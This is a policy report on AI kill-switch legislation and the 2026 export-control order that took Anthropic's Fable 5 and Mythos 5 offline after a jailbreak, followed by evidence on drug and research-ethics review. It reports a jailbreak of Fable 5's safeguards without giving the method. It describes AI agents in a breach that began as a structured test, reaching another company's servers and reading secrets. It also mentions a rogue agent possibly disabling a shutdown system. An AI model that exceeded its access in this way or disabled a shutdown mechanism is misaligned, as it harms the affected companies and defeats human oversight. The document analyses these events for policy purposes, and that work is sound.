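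A bigger problem is that the bill counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face breach began in a structured test, and OpenAI did not offer the model mainly responsible to anyone outside the company. A lawyer could argue that the agents had left the test once they were inside another company's servers. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports that argument, because it requires a controlled environment, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so the argument could fail. The department could not fix this itself, because its power to update definitions doesn't cover the definition of an incident.

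*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, nevertheless presents the bill as addressing the problems caused by this breach. The timing may explain the mismatch, since the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The breach may have hastened the bill's introduction, but it can't have inspired the original text.

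### Objections to a compulsory switch

The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that a compulsory switch is a deliberate weakness that attackers will try to exploit. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device the NSA developed in 1993 with built-in government access. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let unauthorised people exploit this access. The article concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because the chip put private messages at risk, whereas a switch could shut down a service.

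The bill gives the government no remote control, which weakens the comparison. Officials would order the company to act, and the company's staff would operate the switch. Companies that host models can already turn them off. Still, such controls are attractive targets. The secrets that the agents read on 19 July included credentials belonging to OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. An attacker who controlled a shutdown system could use it to cut off customers, and a rogue agent might be able to disable it.

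Officials could also abuse the power. The department would decide whether a covered incident had happened, and the definition is broad enough to include a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, which happens in small ways quite often. CyberScoop's article warns that foreign governments may not want to depend on American agents that Washington can have shut down. The bill's main protections are that the response must be proportionate, the department must report to Congress, and a court can review the order.

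Lieu's office replies that the government will try to shut down dangerous systems anyway. It notes that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and argues that a clear process would be better. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, adds that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning customers will trust systems that somebody can stop. That is plausible for American customers, but a foreign government might approve of an off switch and still object to who controls it.

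Stopping a widely used system could itself do a lot of harm. CyberScoop's article predicts that AI agents will become part of banking, power grids and water systems, and TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises similar concerns about businesses that depend on the models. The sponsors propose a graduated response, in which a company might slow the system down, disable one ability, or move customers to a backup or an earlier version before shutting anything off.

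This answers much of the objection, if the backups exist and people have tested them. But the draft requires officials to consider disruption to critical infrastructure only when they write the general rules. An emergency order has to be proportionate to the incident, but the draft doesn't explicitly require anyone to weigh the damage the shutdown would cause.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in January. He is also drafting another bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, so he evidently thinks testing is needed even with an off switch.

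## The 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 12 June 2026 the US government made Anthropic switch off its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after they went on sale. No American statute gives officials a general power to withdraw an AI model, so the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. The department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

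### Before the order

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had filters meant to block hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use its models to find and fix flaws in their software.

Officials already distrusted Anthropic's choice of partners. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, for access to the earlier Mythos model. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government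 asked. The article also cites Washington Post reporting that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched.

In an older dispute, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When they couldn't agree, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which it had never done to an American business. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

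Even so, the government knew about the 9 June launch in advance. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that officials explicitly approved the release of Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company had worked with the US government, AISI and private testers, who spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak. Fable 5 had therefore been through a voluntary government review of the kind that many people propose before the trouble started.

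### How the government stopped the models

The dispute began with Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, whose researchers found a jailbreak in Fable 5 and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which does not name the companies.

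On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Anthropic didn't take them down, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, until further notice. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg article, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

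The order allowed Americans to keep using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, and the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had shut off both models for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that a full shutdown was the real aim and that officials knew a ban on foreigners would cause one. The sequence of events supports that view, since the government first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models altogether and turned to export law only when the company refused.

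### The legal tool

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce control exports of civilian technology that could have military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed regulations. A company can usually check a published list to see whether its product needs a licence. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have added the weights of some AI models to that list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

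BIS can bypass the list by sending an "is informed" letter, which it uses to notify one company privately that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies immediately, without the public comment that normally comes before a new regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but it had never sent one this broad.

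Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick relied on. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The firm thinks the models' hacking abilities give that concern some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for applying the second provision to every foreign person, regardless of country or intended use.

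The order applied to people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the country, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. The usual example is a company showing secret designs to an engineer on a work visa in an American laboratory. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

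The remaining question is what, if anything, Anthropic exports when a foreigner types a question and gets an answer. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three possibilities: the weights, the answers, and access to the running model.

The weights fit the law best, because anyone who has them has the technology. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on weights would affect only the company's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the jailbreak.

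The answers might count if they contain information needed to develop or use something already controlled, such as equipment or software for cyberattacks. That could justify controls on some answers. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick's order restricted the models themselves and did not identify any particular answers or the controlled items they might help someone make.

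The government's case is weakest on access, which is what the order restricted. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In 2016 it added that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

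Commerce could reply that access to a model starts to look like a transfer of technology if enough of the model's answers amount to a rough copy of it. A foreign laboratory can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has complained that foreign competitors do this to its models. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. A skilled person can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule explicitly excludes the running version. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make running software a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation would make a chatbot one.

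Three days after the order, before its text was public, Rozenshtein called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Fortune that the order was "on very shaky legal ground". Given the order's text and BIS's earlier opinions, Bullock's view looks more accurate, at least for ordinary users in the United States.

### Legion Legaltech v. United States

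On 23 June Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the company's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use the model. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded the powers Congress gave it and that the model's output was informational material, which one of the export and sanctions statutes protects.

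Legion dropped its case after the government lifted the controls, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. The dismissal left the export theory untested, so the government could use it again.

A short order can easily end before a court reviews it. Legion sued 11 days after the letter, and the government withdrew the controls a week later. Anthropic had more at stake than any customer, but it needed the government's cooperation to get its models back online, and it chose to comply and negotiate.

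### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Both sides agree that someone found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and that Anthropic kept the model online until it received the order. They disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was and whether Anthropic had a fair chance to deal with it.

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, made the administration's case most fully in public. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks argued that anything that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious by definition. A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of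 the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and that the model had found only a few minor, known software flaws. It objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence and no specific details of the security concern. It also argued that no AI company can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so withdrawing every model that has a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases.

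The company later tested this claim. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The post also discloses that in one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, a fact that Anthropic's statement of 12 June had left out. Every other model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

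These tests are useful evidence about marginal risk. If an attacker could get the same code from a weaker model that was still on sale, withdrawing Fable 5 did not keep that code from anyone. But the tests cover only what Amazon's researchers obtained. Officials feared that the bypass gave access to abilities that only Mythos had, and reproducing a few examples on weaker models cannot rule this out. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, and the administration published no evidence that it did.

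Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents of the Amazon report. Anthropic gave her the report, but she had at least read it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Many of them presumably hadn't seen the evidence, and security professionals also benefit from access to powerful tools.

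The charge that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw is harder to judge. Amazon had told the company about the jailbreak before the government did, so Anthropic had more than 90 minutes to consider it. But the eventual fix took up to two and a half weeks, so Anthropic could not have built it that Friday afternoon. It could only have met the deadline by switching the models off, which it declined to do because it thought the risk was small.

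The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Semafor's source, cited by Tom's Hardware, said the White House also acted because it suspected that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Another official told Axios that models as capable as Mythos had to go through the administration so that the government could first strengthen its own defences.

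These worries call for different remedies. A better filter would address the jailbreak, a shorter list of partners would reduce the risk of Chinese access, and the government could strengthen its own defences only by working on its own computers. The jailbreak is a poor explanation for banning Mythos 5, since Anthropic had deliberately given its partners a version with fewer safeguards. Suspicion about those partners explains that part of the order better.

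### What changed before the models returned

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list and to its own foreign employees, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the number of approved organisations at more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for these partners but did not describe the safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he also reserved the right to change the list at any time.

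On 30 June, after Anthropic had made a technical change and a set of promises, he withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

The technical change was a new classifier trained to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops that technique in over 99% of cases. But it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which are then answered by Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. This probably inconveniences some defenders looking for flaws in their own software.

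Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and supply computing power for government testing. Commerce also set conditions. According to a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments.

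CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's summary doesn't include CAISI's methods or how often its attacks succeeded, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (Miller, 2026) reported three days before the order that the National Cyber Director had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models. If that is right, it would explain why Anthropic, not CAISI, had to describe the result.

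The finding is awkward for the administration if Anthropic has described it accurately, because the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards whose supposed weakness had made Fable 5 too dangerous to sell. The order may still have been justified, since strong safeguards can have one serious flaw. But Commerce hasn't publicly explained which risk fell between 12 and 30 June, or by how much. Lutnick referred only to BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, in a post that Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes.

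### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 came back. Instead, at the government's request, it gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told customers this was "bad news". OpenAI described the arrangement as a short-term step that would lead to wider release within weeks.

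Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes an 8 July Axios report that the administration had approved a broad launch for OpenAI. That was 12 days after the limited release, well within the 30 days that the June order allows for government access, although the order's framework didn't exist yet.

The framework followed at the start of August, and the White House kept it private. It could have answered some of the questions raised by the Fable 5 case, such as what makes a jailbreak serious enough to withdraw a model and who decides when the model may return. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information about the framework.

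Anthropic has proposed an answer to the question about seriousness. Working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a common scale that would score each jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

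The first of these is the same as marginal risk. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on it, so the company has an obvious interest in the scale being used. But a government that has a better scale could publish it, and with an agreed scale the two sides could have argued in June about something more specific than whether the jailbreak was "serious".

### Whether this is licensing in practice

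The letter of 12 June explicitly required Anthropic to apply for a licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Lutnick later wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The claim of de facto licensing is about what other developers have done since.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that three steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single one created it: the government punished one company, OpenAI then held back GPT-5.6 on request, and the administration wrote a framework that it has not made public. He worries most about favouritism. In his hypothetical example, officials working without published rules secretly count the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic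 may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to give the executive a clear but temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

The administration replies that its review process is voluntary and that it used export controls only because Anthropic would not cooperate. Although the June order disclaimed mandatory licensing, Commerce acted under a separate law. Officials also told Axios that they didn't regard other companies' models as threats because none had passed Mythos's level.

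Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. He denied that it was based on a phone call and said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026). This is hard to reconcile with a purely voluntary system, because a company that may face export controls if it stays out has a strong reason to join.

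The best evidence for de facto licensing is how companies responded to requests. Anthropic turned one down on 12 June and received an order the same afternoon. OpenAI agreed to one two weeks later and had its full launch 12 days after that. When the White House asked both companies in September to keep new models from British testers, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. This evidence is limited to two companies, and OpenAI might have agreed to a staged release of a model with strong hacking abilities even if nothing had happened to Anthropic. But Conner's description fits what the companies did in the summer of 2026 better than "voluntary" does.

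### Speed, accuracy and abuse

Anthropic shut the models down little more than a day after Jassy spoke with Bessent, and less than five hours after Lutnick's letter arrived. A government can therefore stop a hosted model quickly, even without a law written for the purpose. But Fable 5 had already been on sale for three days, and the order could not take back anything people had obtained from it.

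Commerce moved that quickly partly by skipping steps. Kessler confirmed that other agencies did not review the order, and said that "is informed" letters don't require such a review. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked whether skipping that review was lawful for an emerging-technology control, whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and whether Anthropic had seen the facts behind the order before it took effect. Going through such questions first might have added days, which could matter a great deal in a real emergency. But officials could ask them after stopping a model and before deciding how long to keep it offline.

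Restoring access took much longer than removing it. Fable 5's users waited more than 18 days. Organisations defending their networks with Mythos 5 waited at least 14 days, and many foreign partners waited longer, even though nobody had accused most of them of anything. European politicians began to describe American control over the models as a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own models.

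Nobody outside the government can say with confidence whether the order was right. Anthropic's tests and the outside experts suggest it was a false alarm, or at least an overreaction. But the jailbreak was real, and officials may have had classified information about who was using Mythos. The lack of any known harm from the jailbreak is little help in judging the order, because there would have been none whether the order was correct or unnecessary. A useful record would need to cover more than one case and include the technical findings behind each order, even if officials released them only after the flaw was fixed.

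The evidence of abuse is also mixed. The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months, it acted against no other company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out of the Pentagon. But the complaint came from a major investor in Anthropic, and Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes. The government also lifted the controls within three weeks, though it could have kept them in place for much longer if it had wanted to destroy the company.

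But the process was dangerous even if no official had a bad motive. Lutnick could take a product away from hundreds of millions of people without giving a reason, so the letter could have read the same if he had acted out of spite. He could also choose later which organisations got the product back.

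## Measured results of review in medicine and research

Americans have needed government clearance to sell a new drug since 1938, and researchers have needed an ethics board's approval for most experiments on people since the 1970s. Economists have decades of data on drug review, and they have reached some useful conclusions but still disagree about others.

### Two kinds of error

A reviewer can err by approving something harmful or useless, which statisticians call a Type I error, or by rejecting or delaying something that would have helped, a Type II error. With a fixed amount of evidence, making one error rarer makes the other more common. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) point out in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* that a regulator could avoid ever approving a bad drug by rejecting every drug.

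Bad approvals are much easier to see than bad delays. A patient injured by a drug can be identified and may sue, while the family of a patient who died because a drug came two years late may never have heard of it, and neither may the patient. *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman, 1977) quotes an FDA commissioner who said that his agency could not find one congressional hearing in its history on a failure to approve a drug, but that hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count. Officials could easily learn from this that delay was safer for them.

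An agency can delay approvals for years before anyone outside it objects. According to Seidman, the FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and its staff attributed this to one official who distrusted drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs.

The loss is harder to see when a government holds back an AI model than when it withdraws one, because people who have never used a model don't know what they are missing. Fable 5 already had customers when it went offline, so the loss was obvious within hours, and one customer sued.

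### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. The FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey kept it off the US market because she thought the manufacturer had tested it inadequately. Her decision is the most famous success of advance review, and she made it under an earlier law that required evidence of safety but not of effectiveness.

The old law, however, let companies give unapproved drugs to doctors for "investigational" use with almost no supervision. Seidman reports that about 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients, 624 of whom were reported as pregnant. Ten babies had deformities after their mothers took these tablets. Doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

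Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug worked, not just that it was safe, and they needed the FDA's permission before testing it on people. The amendments also ended automatic approval for drugs the FDA had not ruled on by a deadline. Paperwork grew. Parke-Davis had submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938, and by 1968 it needed about 72,000 for an anaesthetic.

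It isn't clear that the new tests would have caught thalidomide. An article from the Cato Institute quotes two drug researchers who believe the tests would have failed to, because the strain of rodent that revealed the defect was not commonly used and a trial of ordinary size could have missed it. The controls on experimental use are easier to defend, since the American injuries came from drugs that the FDA had never approved.

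### What the 1962 law cost

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure whether the law had done more good than harm. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a formula nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman fitted an equation to data from 1948 to 1962. It predicted the number of new drugs from how many prescriptions people filled, how much they spent on doctors, and how many new drugs companies had already introduced. Using figures for later years, he got a prediction of about 41 new drugs a year. Companies introduced about 25 fewer a year, and he attributed the whole gap to the law.

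To check whether the drugs missing from the market would have been useless, Peltzman looked at whether sales of new drugs dropped as doctors gained experience with them. He found little sign of this before or after 1962. He estimated that the law deprived consumers of benefits worth $300–400 million a year, and that weaker price competition cost them another $50 million. On assumptions that favoured the law, it saved them perhaps $100 million a year or a little more on ineffective drugs, but he thought this figure should be cut by more than half. The net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on the $5 billion that Americans spent on drugs.

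Peltzman even suggested that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have produced much the same data. This is a serious criticism, because a review that removes good and bad products in equal proportion is no better than random selection. One of his own tests was somewhat more favorable to the FDA. Using evaluations by the American Medical Association, he classed 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as ineffective or poor value, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and he argued that such drugs still wasted about the same share of the benefit from new drugs as before.

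The main criticism of the gap of 25 drugs a year is that Peltzman's equation left out supply-side changes around 1962, as Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas note in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. Companies may have used up the easier discoveries of the 1950s. Better toxicology made testing more expensive, and some companies would have done it without a legal requirement to avoid lawsuits. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and manufacturers. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate committee that the number of adventurous drugs would have fallen even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

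Comparison with Britain provides a partial check, because these other changes should have affected both countries. Peltzman reports that the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. Such a fall is hard to explain without the American law, so regulation probably caused much of the decline, though not necessarily all.

William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared Britain with the United States drug by drug. He concluded that Britain had gained more from getting drugs early than it had lost to side effects, and he wanted the United States to approve drugs sooner and monitor them more closely afterwards. His work had more influence at the FDA than Peltzman's because it named specific drugs. When Peltzman appeared before the Senate, Senator Gaylord Nelson demanded that he name "just one significant drug entity" that Americans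 were missing. Peltzman, an economist, declined. He had also argued that many of the missing drugs had never been developed, so they could not be named.

Peltzman's figures are a poor guide to the cost of AI review because his 1973 article leaves out drug safety. It measures what people lost when the government required proof that drugs worked. Nobody in the AI debate proposes keeping a chatbot off the market because it doesn't work well. Peltzman did address safety in a longer study, where he thought Americans would probably be better off accepting more risk of another thalidomide disaster in return for faster breakthroughs. Seidman calls that analysis highly speculative. An FDA witness objected, saying he didn't know what dollar value to put on a child born without arms or legs.

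### Faster review and the problem of Vioxx

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act to reduce delays in drug review without lowering the standard of evidence. Drug companies pay fees to the FDA, and the agency agrees to meet targets for reviewing applications. The best-known assessment of the Act is *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008).

In an earlier version, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), Philipson's team estimated that faster review had saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years by getting drugs to patients sooner. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused a loss of at most about 56,000 life-years, less than a third of the lowest estimate of the gain. They called the loss figure an extreme upper bound because they attributed every withdrawal to faster review and assumed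 that no patient had benefited from the withdrawn drugs.

But the upper bound may be far too low. The team took its count of injuries from reports that patients, doctors and companies sent to the FDA, and many side effects never get reported. One of the withdrawn drugs was Vioxx, a painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks. In 2005 a team led by David Graham, an FDA safety officer, used the records of a large Californian health plan to estimate that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States, about 44% of them fatal. Even the lower figure implies about 39,000 deaths. If each person lost ten years of life, the loss from Vioxx alone was about 390,000 life-years, more than the whole gain from faster review.

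That doesn't prove faster review was a mistake, because nobody knows whether a slower review would have rejected Vioxx. If it would have approved the drug too, the 1992 law caused none of those deaths. Another FDA official also dismissed Graham's figure as the product of a model with many assumptions. The episode does show that one bad approval of a widely used product can outweigh the benefits of many good decisions, and that an assessment of review depends heavily on whether anyone counts the harm properly after release.

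Delaying approval also causes harm. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, found that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, partly because of its effect on the wider economy. He also points out that people waiting for an approved treatment may turn to unproven remedies outside the FDA's control. Similarly, while a reviewer holds back a model with strong safeguards, the developer's customers could download an open-weight model with none.

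### How strict a reviewer should be

The FDA normally asks for a trial result that a useless drug would have only a 2.5% chance of producing. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the threshold that would minimise total harm to patients. It was 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and hard to treat, and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. By this measure, the standard threshold is much too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer.

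The 2015 paper by Montazerhodjat and Lo sets out the calculation. Suppose that *N* people have the disease and the trial puts *n* people in each of two groups. Let *α* be the chance of approving a useless drug, *β* the chance of rejecting a good one, *c₁* the harm to each patient from a useless drug's side effects, and *c₂* the harm to each patient from going without a good drug. If a new drug is equally likely to be good or useless, the expected harm is:

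½(*Nc₁α* + *nc₁*) + ½(*Nc₂β* + *γnNc₂*)

The terms with *α* and *β* represent the two errors. The other two terms represent the harm from the trial itself, which exposes *n* people to a drug that may be useless and makes everyone else wait for one that may be good. *γ*, set at 0.00004, is the harm from the delay that each extra person in the trial adds. A computer finds the trial size and approval threshold that minimize the total.

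Montazerhodjat and Lo used American data on death and disability to estimate the harms on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). They set *c₁* at 0.07 for every drug. To calculate *c₂*, they added the number of deaths a disease caused to the years people lived with disability because of it, then divided the total by the number of people who had the disease or died from it.

| Disease | Harm from going without a good drug (*c₂*) | Best approval threshold | People in each trial group |
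| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

After the trial, approving a drug does less expected harm than rejecting it if the probability that it works is greater than *c₁*/(*c₁* + *c₂*). This threshold is 0.07/0.78, or about 9%, for pancreatic cancer and 0.07/0.12, or about 58%, for prostate cancer. Someone with pancreatic cancer can reasonably try a drug that will probably fail, because the disease is about ten times as harmful as the side effects.

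The exact thresholds are less reliable than the pattern, because the calculation uses one average for side effects, which differ greatly between drugs. It also assumes that half of new drugs work. If fewer do, the best threshold is stricter.

A reviewer could apply the same rule to an AI model, with *c₁* as the harm from releasing a dangerous model and *c₂* as the harm from holding back a safe one. If a dangerous release would do 999 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, the reviewer should be at least 99.9% sure that the model is safe. No test described above could justify that much confidence, so the decision would depend mostly on what the reviewer believed beforehand. There are also no data on harms from AI comparable to the medical data on death and disability. Still, the rule shows why one standard for all models would be a mistake. For example, a reviewer can accept more doubt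 about a hosted model than about an open-weight one with the same abilities.

### Ethics boards

The results of drug review have long been debated, but NBER's *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* argues that no drug could win approval on evidence as weak as that for the FDA's own policies. There is much less evidence on the results of review by research ethics boards.

Institutional review boards at American universities and hospitals review research on people before it starts, and can demand changes or refuse permission. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) found 43 studies of American boards. The studies showed that boards differed in how they applied federal rules, how long they took and what they decided. None measured whether the boards effectively protected participants.

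Later work has not filled the gap. Nicholls and colleagues (2015) examined 198 studies of ethics review from around the world and found no controlled trials of review procedures, randomised or otherwise. Most of the studies were about how boards were organised and how quickly they worked. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, was still recommending that the health department look into ways to measure how effective the boards are.

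This isn't evidence that the boards fail. Serious injuries in research are uncommon, almost all the research that could provide a comparison has also been reviewed, and some researchers presumably design safer studies because they expect questions. But the disagreements between boards are a bad sign, because if two boards reach opposite decisions about the same study, at least one has probably made a mistake, and nobody checks which one was wrong.

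### Review of risky pathogen research

The US government's review of experiments that might make a virus more dangerous is closer to AI review, because the feared accident is rare but could be enormous. Concern grew after a dispute over bird flu papers (discussed below), and in 2014 the government paused funding for some of this work. In 2017 the health department replaced the pause with a review process for research expected to create or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens.

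By the start of 2023, only three projects had reached the department's review committee. The committee reviewed a proposal only if the funding agency, usually the National Institutes of Health, decided that it met the definition and referred it. A GAO report that January criticised the definition as too vague because the policy didn't explain what it meant to "reasonably anticipate" that an experiment would produce such a pathogen.

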